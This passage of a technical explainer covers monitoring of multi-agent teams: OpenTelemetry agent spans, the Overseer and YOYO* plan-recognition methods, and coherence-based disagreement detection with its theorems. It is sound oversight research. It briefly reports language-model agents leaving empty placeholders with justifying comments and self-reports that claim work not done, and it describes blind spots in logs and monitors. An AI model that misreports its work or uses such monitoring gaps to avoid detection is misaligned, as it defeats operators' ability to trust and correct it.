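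Gaps in the evidence affect obligations and prohibitions differently. If a coder must run its tests, one observed test run shows that it has met the obligation. If the monitor observes no test run, the coder may have skipped the tests or run them unobserved, and the monitor can't tell which unless it has observed, or can infer, everything the coder did. For a prohibition, a single observation proves a violation, but proving compliance requires full coverage. An operator who wants an alarm for a skipped step therefore needs a complete record of the places where that step could happen.

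Few operators have the resources to observe everything, so *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a monitor that selects which observation resources to deploy. It also matters which agents are watched, because some, called key agents, reveal more about the team's plan than others.

### What language-model agents leave behind

For the evacuation team, messages were easy to observe and actions were hard. The actions of language-model agents are often easy to observe, because the framework can log every tool request without any change to the agents. Reading the logs takes more work than collecting them.

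| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Hand-offs, requests and announced changes of stage | Interpreting free prose | Agents stay silent or pass on mistakes |
| Tool calls and results | What each agent tried to do and what came back | Reading a very large log | The purpose is missing, and one call can start a script that does many things |
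| File changes | The actual state of the work | Checking what the changes do | The author may be unclear, and some actions change no file |
| Stated reasoning | Why an agent is about to act | Storing and reading long texts | The text may not match what led to the action |
| Self-reports | The agent's view of its stage and results | Extra instructions and extra text | The agent repeats its own misunderstanding or claims work it has not done |

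The framework may not save all this. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does, has a draft standard for agents called *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. It defines "spans", which are records of single timed operations, such as invoking an agent, executing a tool or running a workflow. A span for invoking an agent must include the type of operation and the company that provides the model. It should include the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation it belongs to and the model requested, if these are available, as well as the type of any error that ended the operation. The standard also recommends recording how many tokens of text the model read and wrote.

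The agent's instructions and the messages it receives are "opt-in", so a tool that follows the conventions leaves them out unless somebody turns them on. The default fields alone would show that Coder B ran for four minutes on a certain model without an error, but they would not show that it was building against an outdated interface.

Even with everything turned on, the fields for invoking an agent don't record the team plan the agent is executing or the teammates who should share it. *TinyFish's the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a company's commentary on the conventions, notes that the fields record which software ran, which suits a developer tracing a bug, but not who authorised the agent to act, under what constraints, or whether those constraints held.

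The conventions still have the status "Development" and change often. In May, Greptime (2026) listed changes for generative AI in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including details of tool calls in 1.38 and workflows in 1.41. A monitor that reads these fields needs checking after each upgrade. An earlier design recorded every message as a separate event, so long conversations produced a large number of events that were hard to search. Large numbers of small reports are therefore still a nuisance on modern networks.

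### Agents' reports of their own work

An agent's report of which step it is on is more useful for detecting disagreement than its report of how well the work is going, and the agent can get the step right even when it is badly mistaken about the world. The attacker whose sensor failed would have reported truthfully that it was still flying the route, and comparing this with a report from the attacker that had landed would have been enough to raise the alarm. A question about whether the mission was on course would have been less useful, because the attacker would probably have answered that it was.

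Language-model agents produce many reports of the second kind, and these can mislead. The agents on Bun left empty placeholders in the program and wrote comments justifying them. A monitor that relied on those comments would have found explanations where there was no working code. This example shows that a detailed account can accompany bad work, but not how often that happens, which may well differ between models and tasks.

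An operator can measure how accurate a particular team's reports are by comparing them with the framework's log. For example, coder A's final report might claim that all its tests pass. The log contains every test command that the coder ran through the framework, with the result. If the last test run failed, the claim was false when the coder made it. If the tests passed but the coder edited the code afterwards, the claim is unsupported, although it may still be true. Repeating this comparison over a few hundred finished jobs gives an error rate for that type of claim. The method can't give an error rate for claims such as "the design is sound", because the log contains nothing to compare them with, and a good record on test results is only weak evidence that such claims can be trusted.

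## Inferring what the team is doing from few messages

Overseer overheard about 100 messages in a run, and from these it had to estimate what each of 11 agents was doing at every moment. The agents were silent most of the time, so the program needed rules for interpreting silence as well as messages. Kaminka and colleagues first applied a separate copy of single-agent rules to each agent, which gave very poor results. The results became good only when the researchers made the program treat the agents as a team.

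### The rules for one agent

Overseer divides a run into about 900 short intervals, called ticks. At each tick, it estimates the probability that the agent is executing each plan in the plan hierarchy, given all the messages so far. These probabilities form the belief state. An agent that is executing a sub-plan is also executing the plans above it, so Overseer can give Evacuate a probability of 1 without determining which step of the evacuation a pilot has reached.

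Sometimes an agent has finished one plan but not started the next, perhaps because it is still sending a message. The researchers call such an agent "blocked", and the belief state holds a separate probability for this. The rules use six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $b_t(X, \neg block)$ | Probability that the agent is executing plan X at tick *t* and has not finished it | Overseer updates it at every tick |
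| $b_t(X, block)$ | Probability that the agent has finished X but not started another plan | Overseer updates it at every tick |
| $\pi_{xy}$ | Probability that the agent goes on to plan Y when it finishes X | Counts from earlier runs |
| $\mu_{xy}$ | Probability that the agent sends a message when it goes from X to Y | Counts from earlier runs |
| $\lambda_x$ | 1 divided by the average duration of X | Experts or earlier runs |
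| $\eta_x$ | Probability that an agent that has finished X moves on without a message | Calculated from π and μ |

Suppose the agent announces that it has finished X. Overseer treats messages as true, so only the next plan is in doubt. For every plan Y that can follow X, the new probability is

$$b_{t+1}(Y,\neg block)\;\propto\;\mu_{xy}\,\pi_{xy}\,b_t(X,block)$$

The sign ∝ ("is proportional to") means that Overseer computes the right-hand side for each possible successor and scales the results to add up to 1. The right-hand side is the probability that the agent had finished X, chose Y and sent a message on the way. A plan therefore becomes more probable if agents often choose it after X, and also if they usually announce that choice.

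An announcement that the agent is starting X works in the same way, except that the agent may have come from any plan W that can precede X:

$$b_{t+1}(X,\neg block)\;\propto\;\sum_W \mu_{wx}\,\pi_{wx}\,b_t(W,block)$$

The sum matters for an ambiguous name such as Land-Troops, which can mean the pickup or the drop-off. Suppose the agent has just finished the plan before the pickup with probability 0.3, or the plan before the drop-off with probability 0.1. If the two transitions are otherwise alike, the message makes the pickup 75% likely. When a message fits only one place in the tree, the plan there gets a probability of 1.

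At most ticks there is no message, and Overseer has to allow for the possibility that the agent has moved on silently. It models the duration of each lowest-level plan as an exponential random variable, which means that

$$\Pr(X \text{ ends within } \tau \text{ ticks}) = 1-e^{-\lambda_x\tau}$$

For a single tick, the probability is $1-e^{-\lambda_x}$, however long the agent has already spent on X. A plan with sub-plans ends when its last sub-plan ends. If X has ended and Overseer has overheard nothing, the probability that the agent went on to Y is

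$$\Pr(Y \mid X \text{ ended, no message}) = \frac{(1-\mu_{xy})\,\pi_{xy}}{\eta_x},\qquad \eta_x=\sum_z (1-\mu_{xz})\,\pi_{xz}$$

where the sum runs over all the plans *z* that can follow X. Silence counts against a plan that agents usually announce. If agents announce every move out of X, $\eta_x$ is 0, and an agent that finishes X stays in the blocked state until Overseer overhears a message.

### A worked example

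Suppose an agent has just started plan X, which takes 60 ticks on average. Plans Y and Z are equally likely to follow. Agents announce the move to Y 90% of the time and the move to Z 20% of the time.

The chance that X ends in any one tick is $1-e^{-1/60}$, or about 1.7%, and the chance that it ends within 60 ticks is $1-e^{-1}$, or about 63%. The second figure is more than half because a few very long durations pull the average of an exponential distribution above its median.

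Once X has ended, the probabilities of Y and Z depend on whether there was a message:

| Next plan | Chosen without a message | Probability after silence | Chosen with a message | Probability after a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Z | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.18 |

The message in the right-hand columns means only that X is over, so it fits both plans. It is still strong evidence for Y, because an agent on its way to Z would probably have sent nothing. Silence is evidence for Z for the same reason.

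Because the end time of X is uncertain, Overseer has to combine these figures with the durations. After 60 silent ticks, and ignoring whatever follows Y and Z, the probabilities are 37% that the agent is still executing X, 25% that it has moved silently to Z, 3% that it has moved silently to Y, and 35% that it has finished X and is blocked. If a message then announces the end of X, Overseer rules out an earlier silent move and assigns 82% to Y and 18% to Z.

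Reimplementations of Overseer should calculate the blocked share from the equations. The published pseudo-code subtracts $\eta_x$ from the probability that X has just ended, but the equations imply multiplying that probability by $1-\eta_x$. At the first tick of this example, the subtraction would give a probability of about −0.43.

The exponential model is popular with engineers because it needs little computation. Overseer computes the next belief state from the current one without tracking how long the agent has been executing its plan, and the computation for each agent grows only in proportion to the number of plans and transitions. Kaminka and colleagues considered a dynamic belief network, a more general model of how uncertain quantities change over time, but its computation at each tick would have grown exponentially with the square of the number of plans.

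Few real plans behave like this. In the model, an agent that has spent five times the average duration on a plan is no closer to finishing than one that has just begun, whereas a real helicopter gets closer to the end of its route as it flies. The researchers accepted this error for speed and hoped that other evidence would make up for it.

### Why eleven separate estimates fail

The earliest version of Overseer kept a separate copy of the plan tree for each agent and updated it using only that agent's messages. It estimated the team's state by taking the most probable plan for each agent. These estimates were correct less than 4% of the time on average across the ten runs in the evaluation.

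When a pilot announces the start of Fly-Flight-Plan, Overseer gives this plan a probability of 1 and rules out Process-Orders, which comes earlier. If the pilot then sends no more messages, some probability moves from Fly-Flight-Plan to Landing-Zone-Maneuvers at every tick, at a rate that depends only on the flight's average duration. If this flight takes twice as long as usual, Overseer will estimate that the pilot is landing while it is still on its way. The error remains until the pilot sends another message, which could be many plans later with one message for every 20 changes of state. Some agents sent so few messages that Overseer's estimates of their state rested almost entirely on average durations.

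Errors about individual agents also add up. The scoring seems to have counted a check as correct only when the method was right about all 11 agents. Under that rule, a method that is right about each agent 75% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole team right only 4% of the time. The separate estimates may therefore have been right about any one agent much more often than 4% of the time.

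Kaminka and colleagues turned to evidence that the separate estimates did not use, rather than building a better model of durations. A better model could, for instance, have allowed for how many times an agent had already executed the same plan in the run. But that would have required storing the agent's history and doing more computation at each update, and the model would have needed refining as the application grew.

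### Letting one message count for everyone

A team member announces that a plan is over to change what its teammates do, so the message is also evidence about the recipients, provided they act on it. Kaminka and colleagues replaced the assumption that agents are independent with the assumption that they coordinate successfully. Overseer therefore ranks team hypotheses higher when they have high coherence, meaning that agents that should share a plan are executing the same one.

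For example, Overseer can infer what every helicopter in a flight team is doing from a single message. Suppose the whole team is flying its route when one transport announces that it is starting Transport-Operations. All transports should execute this plan together, so Overseer infers that the others have started it too. The plan is part of Landing-Zone-Maneuvers, which the transports share with the escorts, so Overseer also infers that the escorts have reached the landing zone and are executing their part, Escort-Operations.

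The assumption also greatly reduces the number of possibilities. If each of 11 agents could be executing any of 40 plans, there are $40^{11}$, or about $4\times10^{17}$, ways to assign a plan to every agent, but only 40 of these assign the same plan to all of them. This count is simplified, because agents in different subteams may properly be executing different sub-plans.

Coherence helps even more when Overseer has already narrowed down the possibilities for one agent. Suppose three agents share a plan, and the evidence leaves two possible plans for one of them, five for another and eight for the third. There are 80 combinations, but all three agents agree in at most two of them, because the agent with the fewest possible plans limits the others.

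The assumption is reasonable for agents that run STEAM but would be weaker for the invented coding team. If the planner sends out a new version of the interface file, a monitor that makes this assumption will infer that both coders are using the new version, even if Coder B is still using the old one.

### Learning when to expect a message

Overseer cannot detect from coherence when the team moves from one plan to the next, so it uses predictions of when agents communicate. If an agent always sends a message between Fly-Flight-Plan and Landing-Zone-Maneuvers, then a team that has sent none is still flying, however long the flight has taken. In the equations, $\mu$ for that transition is 1, so no probability can move to the landing plan without a message.

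Overseer learned these predictions by rote. During a run, it recorded which plans the agents announced and whether they announced the start or the end, then predicted the same announcements in later runs. In one demonstration, Kaminka and colleagues used predictions learned from run G alone and applied them unchanged to other runs. With the predictions, Overseer often had only one or two plans to consider, compared with 10 to 20 without them.

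It is often easier to predict that some member of a team will send a message than to predict which one. Several helicopters may be looking for the civilians, and nobody can know in advance which will arrive first, but whichever does will send the others the location. Until that message comes, a monitor can conclude that none of them has found the civilians. This inference requires a value of $\mu$ for the whole team, which a separate plan tree for each agent cannot hold.

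A monitor can also make predictions from its knowledge of the task. The agent that searches databases for enemy threats has to answer a query before the helicopters fly each route, so if Overseer hasn't overheard its answer, the team probably hasn't started a new route. Kaminka and colleagues stress that a monitor needs only an approximation of how agents decide to communicate. Agents using STEAM weigh the drawbacks of sending a message against the harm of a misunderstanding, while the learned list contains only the results.

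### One plan tree for the whole team

Overseer would have to link every pair of agents for every plan they share to apply coherence to separate plan trees. Eleven agents form 55 pairs, so 40 shared plans would need up to 2,200 links, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team's size. The YOYO\* algorithm avoids this by using one plan tree for the entire team.

In this tree, the probability of a plan is the probability that every agent assigned to it is executing it. Accordingly, $\pi_{xy}$ becomes the probability that the whole team or subteam goes from X to Y together, and $\mu_{xy}$ the probability that at least one member announces the move. The predictions about unknown senders are now easy to include.

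YOYO\* also passes probability down the tree differently from Overseer. Suppose Landing-Zone-Maneuvers has a probability of 0.6. For a single pilot whose role is unknown, Overseer would split this into 0.3 for Escort-Operations and 0.3 for Transport-Operations, because the pilot can execute only one of them. YOYO\* gives both plans 0.6, because if the team is at the landing zone, the escorts and the transports are both there doing their own jobs.

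When a transport announces that it is starting Transport-Operations, YOYO\* goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the sender's subteam and raises the probability of Transport-Operations and its first steps.
2. It moves up the tree and raises the probability of Landing-Zone-Maneuvers.
3. Because the escorts share this plan, it moves down again and raises the probability of Escort-Operations, including the steps inside it.
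4. It continues upwards to Execute-Mission and Evacuate, going down into other branches wherever another subteam shares the plan.

The name comes from this movement up and down. On the way down, YOYO\* keeps the relative weights of the steps it adjusts. For instance, suppose the escorts' operations had a total probability of 0.4, with 0.3 on the first step and 0.1 on the second. If the message raises the total to 1, the two steps get 0.75 and 0.25. The message shows that the escorts are at the landing zone but not which step they have reached, so Overseer's earlier estimate of their progress still applies.

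An earlier paper on Overseer by Kaminka and colleagues reports that YOYO\* uses 66 plan nodes, 91% fewer than the 726 in 11 separate trees. Each additional agent adds one node to the team hierarchy, instead of the 66 that another separate tree would add. At a tick without messages, the work depends only on the size of the plan tree. The work is greatest when every agent sends a message about a different plan at the same time, but this never happened in the evacuation. The worst case to expect there was three agents announcing different plans at once, about once per run.

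Speed was important because operators used Overseer to follow the mission live. A modern computer could easily hold 726 nodes, but there would still be far too many incoherent hypotheses to examine one by one. *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* (Kaminka and Bowling, 2001) presents a related method, YOYO, for detecting disagreements, and also identifies the exponential growth in the number of hypotheses as a main obstacle to monitoring larger teams.

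YOYO\* is efficient because it leaves out every hypothesis in which members of a team disagree about a plan they should share. Two agents can still work through their own steps at different speeds, as long as both sets of steps belong to the same shared plan. But the tree cannot represent one transport at the landing zone while another is still flying the route, unless the team hierarchy puts them in different subteams and lets those subteams take different paths.

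The second helicopter failure shows how this can mislead an operator. If Overseer had monitored that team, it would have overheard the scout's message telling the attackers to join it. YOYO\* would then have placed all three pilots in the joining plan, including the attacker that never received the message. That attacker sent nothing afterwards, so no later message would have corrected the estimate, and the operator would have seen a team in full agreement.

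YOYO\* can still detect some disagreements that it cannot represent. If an agent sends a message about a plan the team should have left long ago, the algorithm finds no state that fits and can report a failure, though Kaminka and colleagues mention that this takes a few additional checks. They also cite earlier proofs about what a monitor can detect by considering coherent hypotheses. This kind of detection works only if the agent that has fallen behind sends a message, and an agent waiting for instructions may have no reason to send one.

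### How accurate Overseer was

Kaminka and colleagues tested Overseer on ten runs of the evacuation, labelled A to J, each lasting 10 to 20 minutes. In every run, they compared the agents' actual state with Overseer's most probable hypothesis at 22 to 45 points. They did this for five versions of the program:

| Version | How it chose a hypothesis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | Average durations, one agent at a time | Below 4% on average |
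| Coherence only | At random among the coherent hypotheses | About 15 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Coherence and durations | The most probable coherent hypothesis | Higher again, but very variable |
| Coherence and predictions | At random among those the learned predictions allowed | Usually better than with durations, but not in runs B and J |
| All three | The most probable hypothesis, using everything | 84% on average, from 72% in run E to 97% in run I |

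The learned predictions helped a surprising amount, given that the version that used them without durations broke ties at random. But a random choice between two hypotheses is right half the time, while even a well-informed choice among 15 can easily be wrong. Combining all three techniques worked best in every run, even though the model of durations was crude and the predictions came from simple memorisation. Kaminka and colleagues conclude that several simple techniques with different weaknesses can together replace one sophisticated technique. Their results support this for the evacuation, but they didn't build a sophisticated technique for comparison.

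All ten runs used the same application. Run G was one of the ten and also supplied the predictions in the learning demonstration, so its result may be somewhat inflated. The number of checks per run matches the number of message exchanges, which suggests that the checks followed the messages. If so, the 84% is an average over messages, not over time, so a long silence would have counted no more than a short one.

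To test how much Overseer depended on overhearing every message, the researchers hid a random 10% of the messages from it in runs E, I and J. They repeated this three times for each run, hiding different messages each time. Before these trials, they lowered the probability of each expected message from 1 to 0.9 so that Overseer wouldn't keep waiting for messages the team had already sent. Accuracy hardly changed in run E, fell by less than eight percentage points in run I, and fell by slightly more than ten in run J.

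This is a good result for a monitor with an imperfect connection, but the conditions were favourable. Overseer had the correct loss rate in advance, and the losses were scattered at random. In a real outage, a monitor would more likely lose all the messages from one site for several minutes. More importantly, the messages hidden from Overseer still reached the agents, so the team stayed in agreement and the assumption of coherence remained true. If the agents themselves had lost 10% of their messages, some of them would probably have fallen behind, and YOYO\* would have had no hypothesis that described the team correctly.

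### Comparison with people

The researchers used the same three runs to compare Overseer with people. Five novices, who knew about hierarchical control structures but not about the evacuation or overhearing, received the messages in printed books. They also had the plan hierarchy, the team hierarchy and the average durations. After each message, the book gave the elapsed time, and the novices wrote down what they thought the agents were doing at that point. They could take as long as they liked but couldn't look ahead or change earlier answers. An answer that named only a general part of the plan tree counted as wrong.

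The novices averaged no more than 70% even in their best run, and generally scored at least 15 percentage points below the expert, who was Kaminka, the paper's first author. Overseer did better than Kaminka in runs I and J but much worse in run E.

Kaminka and colleagues describe this in their abstract as monitoring "at human-expert levels", which is a strong claim to base on one person and three runs. The expert was Kaminka, who knew the application as well as anyone and had already worked with these runs, so the comparison at least wasn't biased in the program's favour. The comparison with the novices is less even, because their materials didn't include the learned list of which plans the agents announce, one of Overseer's most useful sources of information.

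Kaminka's accuracy stayed fairly constant across the three runs, while Overseer's rose and fell much as the novices' did. His result in run E suggests that the messages contained enough information to follow the team, and that Overseer's model failed to use it. His familiarity with the run may also explain part of the difference. Even so, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence is missing.

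### When agents crashed

Runs B and J, the two with unusually many crashed or silent agents, are especially relevant to detecting failures. In these runs, the predictions Overseer learned from successful runs were less useful than the average durations. Kaminka and colleagues explain in their earlier paper that agents in run J sent messages about the failures instead of their usual ones.

The learned list had no entries for such messages, so it couldn't rule out many hypotheses. The version that relied on coherence and predictions had to choose at random among those that remained. The equations also suggest that if the team had moved on without an announcement that the list marked as certain, the probability would have stayed with the old plan until another message arrived.

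Part of the difference between the techniques was luck. Plans in run J happened to take close to their average time, which made the duration model look better than usual. That model also did well in run C, in which no agent failed. With all three techniques together, Overseer still followed run J better than Kaminka did. Overseer's lowest score came in run E, so crashes don't necessarily lead to a poor overall result.

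Overall accuracy can be misleading, however. Suppose three of a run's 30 checks fall in the minutes when an agent has crashed and the others are trying to recover. A monitor could be wrong at all three and still score 90%. That may be good enough for an operator who wants to follow the mission's progress, but not for one who wants to know about failures. The evaluation doesn't report accuracy during failures separately. It also includes no run in which a failure stopped the team from completing its task, since the team succeeded in all ten.

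Kaminka and colleagues built Overseer mainly to show operators how a mission was progressing, and they describe failure detection as a secondary goal. For tracking progress, it makes sense to assume that the team agrees, because it usually does. But a failure detector that makes this assumption treats every silent agent as doing what it ought to be doing. The display should therefore show which agents' states come from their own recent messages and which Overseer has inferred from their teammates.

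The predictions that worked badly during crashes can also help detect them. Kaminka and colleagues found that Overseer could use its learned predictions to detect late or missing messages, which revealed failures they hadn't thought of. A missing message may mislead the monitor about the team's state, but its absence is still good evidence that something has changed. A tool for catching failures should report both the hypothesis that best fits recent events and how badly those events fit its predictions.

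This use needs a better model of durations than Overseer's. If a plan lasts 60 ticks on average and agents always announce when they finish, Overseer's exponential model gives a 31% chance of silence after 70 ticks and a 5% chance after 180. But if the plan always takes between 55 and 65 ticks, silence after 70 is already a clear sign of trouble, and the model would not flag it until much later. An operator can correct this without new data, because records of earlier runs contain the spread of the durations as well as the average.

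The monitor needs examples of failure to learn its predictions from. Kaminka and colleagues planned to improve the learning method because rote memorisation did harm when the agents communicated in rare patterns. An operator can start by keeping the logs of failed runs and by crashing agents on purpose in test runs, so that the monitor has a record of the messages the team sends while it recovers. Those logs will cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has seen or thought to cause. To catch other kinds, the monitor has to detect when the messages no longer fit any pattern it has learned.

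## Detecting that team members follow different plans

Overseer followed missions well because it assumed that the agents agreed. A monitor that detects disagreements cannot assume this, so it must infer which plans could explain each agent's behaviour, then check whether all the agents could be following the same one. Kaminka and Tambe built a monitor of this kind for the helicopter pilots and proved when its alarms are reliable.

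### Comparing plans from the top down

After one attacker has missed the way-point, the two attackers are on these paths through the plan tree:

| Level | Attacker that missed the way-point | Attacker that landed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Execute-Mission | Execute-Mission |
| 2 | Fly-Flight-Plan | Wait-at-Point |
| 3 | Fly-Route | Just-Wait |
| 4 | Traveling | |
| 5 | Low-Level | |

The monitor compares the paths level by level:

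1. It starts at the top of both paths.
2. If both agents have a team plan at this level and the plans differ, it reports a disagreement and stops.
3. If both have the same team plan, it moves down a level and compares again.
4. If only one agent has a team plan at this level, it reports a disagreement. If neither has one, it stops without an alarm.

Here the monitor raises the alarm at level 2. Because it checks from the top down, it finds the most general plan on which the attackers differ, and the differences at lower levels follow from that difference.

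The comparison stops when it reaches individual plans, because team members may correctly follow different ones. While the team waits at the way-point, for example, the scout follows Scout-Forward and the attackers follow Just-Wait.

### Eight explanations for one correct team

The comparison is easy if the monitor has each agent's path through the plan tree. Usually it has to infer the path from the agent's actions, and several paths may fit. Kaminka and Tambe's plan recogniser, RESL, starts with the whole plan tree for each agent and marks every path that fits the agent's actions.

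Four team plans matter here: Fly (follow the route), Wait (wait at the way-point), Join (join the scout) and Halt (land at once, on orders from headquarters). Suppose all three pilots have correctly switched to Wait. The scout is flying low, which fits both Fly and Wait. Each attacker is on the ground, which fits both Wait and Halt. With two possible plans for each of three agents, there are eight team hypotheses:

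| Scout | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Distinct plans | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | Wait | 1 | 3 |
| Wait | Wait | Halt | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wait | Halt | Wait | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wait | Halt | Halt | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fly | Wait | Wait | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fly | Halt | Halt | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fly | Wait | Halt | 3 | 1 |
| Fly | Halt | Wait | 3 | 1 |

Seven of the eight hypotheses contain a disagreement even though nothing is wrong, so a monitor that picked one at random would usually raise a false alarm. If the monitor is one of the attackers, it knows its own plan and has only four hypotheses left, but three of those still contain a disagreement.

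To choose among the hypotheses, Kaminka and Tambe rank them by coherence, which they define as

$$\text{coherence}=\frac{\text{number of agents}}{\text{number of distinct plans in the hypothesis}}$$

Their monitor selects the most coherent hypothesis because agents that are trying to work together should agree more often than they disagree. It breaks ties at random. Similarly, people who diagnose faulty machines often prefer the explanation with the fewest faults.

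Coherence is a crude measure. In a team of 100, a hypothesis that one agent is following a different plan from the rest and a hypothesis that the team is split in half between two plans both have a coherence of 50. This doesn't affect the alarm, which depends only on whether the chosen hypothesis contains more than one plan. Choosing the most coherent hypothesis therefore means raising the alarm exactly when no single plan fits every agent. Kaminka and Tambe call this policy optimistic.

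The opposite policy, called pessimistic, selects the least coherent hypothesis. It raises the alarm unless the monitor has only one possible plan for each agent and that plan is the same for all of them.

### Eight ways to reach a way-point

Kaminka and Tambe tried both policies on every variant of the missed way-point. Each of the three pilots either detects the way-point and switches to Wait or misses it and stays in Fly, which gives eight cases. In this table, attacker 1 is the monitor:

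| Case | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Scout | Disagreement? | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | Wait | Wait | No | Silent | False alarm |
| 2 | Fly | Wait | Wait | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| 3 | Wait | Fly | Wait | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| 4 | Fly | Fly | Wait | Yes | Miss | Alarm |
| 5 | Wait | Wait | Fly | Yes | Miss | Alarm |
| 6 | Fly | Wait | Fly | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
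| 7 | Wait | Fly | Fly | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| 8 | Fly | Fly | Fly | No | Silent | False alarm |

The optimistic policy raises no false alarms but misses two of the six disagreements. The pessimistic policy misses none but raises false alarms in both cases where the team agrees.

All four errors have the same cause. The scout flies ahead whether or not it has seen the way-point, so its behaviour doesn't show attacker 1 which plan it is following. Attacker 1 therefore sees the same thing in case 1, where nothing has gone wrong, and in case 5, where the scout has missed the way-point. It can't tell case 4 from case 8 either.

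A monitor can also apply both policies. Disagreement is certain if both raise an alarm, and agreement is certain if neither does. If only the pessimistic policy raises an alarm, the monitor has to check whether there is a disagreement, for instance by messaging the scout. This leaves four of the eight cases to check (1, 4, 5 and 8), whereas a monitor using only the pessimistic policy would have to check all eight.

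Halving the checks saves less communication than it seems to, because the eight cases are not equally common. Case 1 is an ordinary mission in which everyone sees the way-point, so attacker 1 would have to question the scout on every successful mission. It would save the message only when it already had proof of a failure. Still, one question at each way-point requires far less communication than the constant reporting that the researchers had ruled out.

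How much ambiguity matters depends on which plans the agents might confuse. Kaminka and Tambe examined the variants of the lost radio message, and the optimistic policy was correct in all of them, whichever pilot was monitoring.

### What coherence can guarantee

Kaminka and Tambe prove that these results are not peculiar to helicopters. Their proofs assume that all members of the team share every team plan, and they call such a team "simple". They also assume that the monitor always considers the plan that an agent is really following. If $M(A,B/P)$ is the set of plans that monitor A considers possible for agent B while B is executing P, this second condition is

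$$P\in M(A,B/P)\quad\text{for every plan } P \text{ that B may execute}$$

The set may contain any number of wrong plans as well.

According to Theorem 1, the optimistic policy is sound under these conditions. Suppose all *n* agents are executing the same plan, $P_0$. The monitor considers $P_0$ for every agent, so its hypotheses include the one that assigns $P_0$ to all of them. That hypothesis has a coherence of *n*, the highest possible. The monitor may choose a different hypothesis with the same coherence, but that one also assigns a single plan to the whole team. Either way the monitor raises no alarm, so any alarm must come from a real disagreement.

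Theorem 2 shows that the pessimistic policy is complete, meaning that it detects every case in which agents execute different plans. If two agents are executing different plans, the correct hypothesis contains at least two plans. The monitor's hypotheses include the correct one, so the least coherent of them also contains at least two plans, and the monitor raises the alarm.

Theorem 3 rules out a better choice between the two. No deterministic rule that chooses a hypothesis by coherence alone can be both sound and complete. To prove this, take a monitor that is executing $P_1$ and a teammate whose actions look identical in $P_1$ and $P_2$. Whichever of the two the teammate is following, the monitor has the same two hypotheses:

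$$H=\{(P_1,P_1),\;(P_1,P_2)\}$$

A deterministic rule always makes the same choice from a given set. If it chooses $(P_1,P_1)$, it misses the disagreement when the teammate is following $P_2$. If it chooses $(P_1,P_2)$, it raises a false alarm when the teammate is following $P_1$.

The proof uses very little about coherence, so it applies equally to any fixed rule whose only input is the set of hypotheses. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, since the coin will sometimes be wrong. The driver at 70 mph escaped the speed camera for the same reason. As in that case, the monitor needs more evidence, such as messages, records of how long plans usually take, or observations from a better position.

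### Letting the whole team watch

The scout is better placed to monitor the team in the missed way-point cases. When Kaminka and Tambe made it the monitor and kept the optimistic policy, it detected all six disagreements and raised no false alarms.

The scout has this advantage because the attackers behave differently in the two plans, flying in Fly and landing in Wait. In case 4, the scout is in Wait and sees both attackers flying. In case 5, the scout has missed the way-point and is still in Fly, but it sees the attackers land. Only the scout can detect the mistake in case 5, although it is the pilot that made it.

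However, the attackers are sometimes better monitors than the scout. Suppose headquarters orders a halt while the team is waiting, and only the scout receives the order. The scout lands and sees both attackers on the ground, as they would be if they had obeyed, so it detects no failure. The attackers are still executing Wait, which requires the scout to be flying, so they detect the failure when it lands.

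These examples suggest having every member watch the others. The team then needs agents whose behaviour separates the plans. Agent B is a key agent for the plans $P_1$ and $P_2$ if nobody watching it could confuse the two:

$$M(A,B/P_1)\cap M(A,B/P_2)=\varnothing\quad\text{for any watching agent } A$$

Being a key agent always relates to a pair of plans, and the same agent may be useless for telling another pair apart. To find the key agents, a designer can start from what each agent visibly does in every plan:

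| Plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Fly | Flies |
| Wait | Land | Flies |
| Halt | Land | Lands |
| Join | Fly | Lands |

An agent is a key agent for two plans if its entries in those two rows differ:

| | Wait | Halt | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Attackers | Attackers and scout | Scout |
| Wait | | Scout | Attackers and scout |
| Halt | | | Attackers |

Kaminka and Tambe's table lists only the attackers as key agents for Fly and Halt, but according to their description of the plans, the scout also behaves differently in those two. The omission doesn't affect the result, because each pair of plans needs only one key agent and every pair here has at least one. Each of the three pilots is a key agent for at least one pair.

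Detection in such a team is sound and complete if every pair of team plans has a key agent and every member watches all the key agents using the optimistic policy (Theorem 4). "Complete" means that each disagreement is detected by at least one member. The conditions of the earlier theorems still apply.

Soundness follows from Theorem 1. For completeness, suppose one member is executing $P_i$ and another is executing $P_j$, and let K be a key agent for these two plans. There are three possibilities:

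- K is executing $P_i$. The member in $P_j$ sees K doing something that doesn't fit $P_j$ and raises the alarm.
- K is executing $P_j$. The member in $P_i$ raises the alarm for the same reason.
- K is executing some other plan, Q. If K's behaviour in Q could pass for both $P_i$ and $P_j$, then K wouldn't be able to separate those two plans. So it fails to fit at least one of them, and the member executing that plan raises the alarm.

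The last step relies on an assumption that Kaminka (2008), in *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams*, states explicitly and calls strong. An agent's behaviour in two plans must either be clearly different or fit both plans equally, whichever plan the agent is following. This can fail when a coding agent only reads files, because it could be at almost any stage of a job. The agent may behave differently when writing the plan than when merging the code, but if it is following a third plan that consists of reading, teammates at both of those stages may think that it is with them.

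In 1999, Kaminka and Tambe called it surprising that simple monitoring by the whole team did better than a more complex method used by a single monitor. The simple method works because each member knows its own plan with certainty. It only has to decide whether a key agent could be following the same plan, not which other plan that agent might be following. A monitor outside the team lacks this knowledge. If it watched case 5, it would see two attackers on the ground and a scout in the air, conclude that everyone could be in Wait, and raise no alarm.

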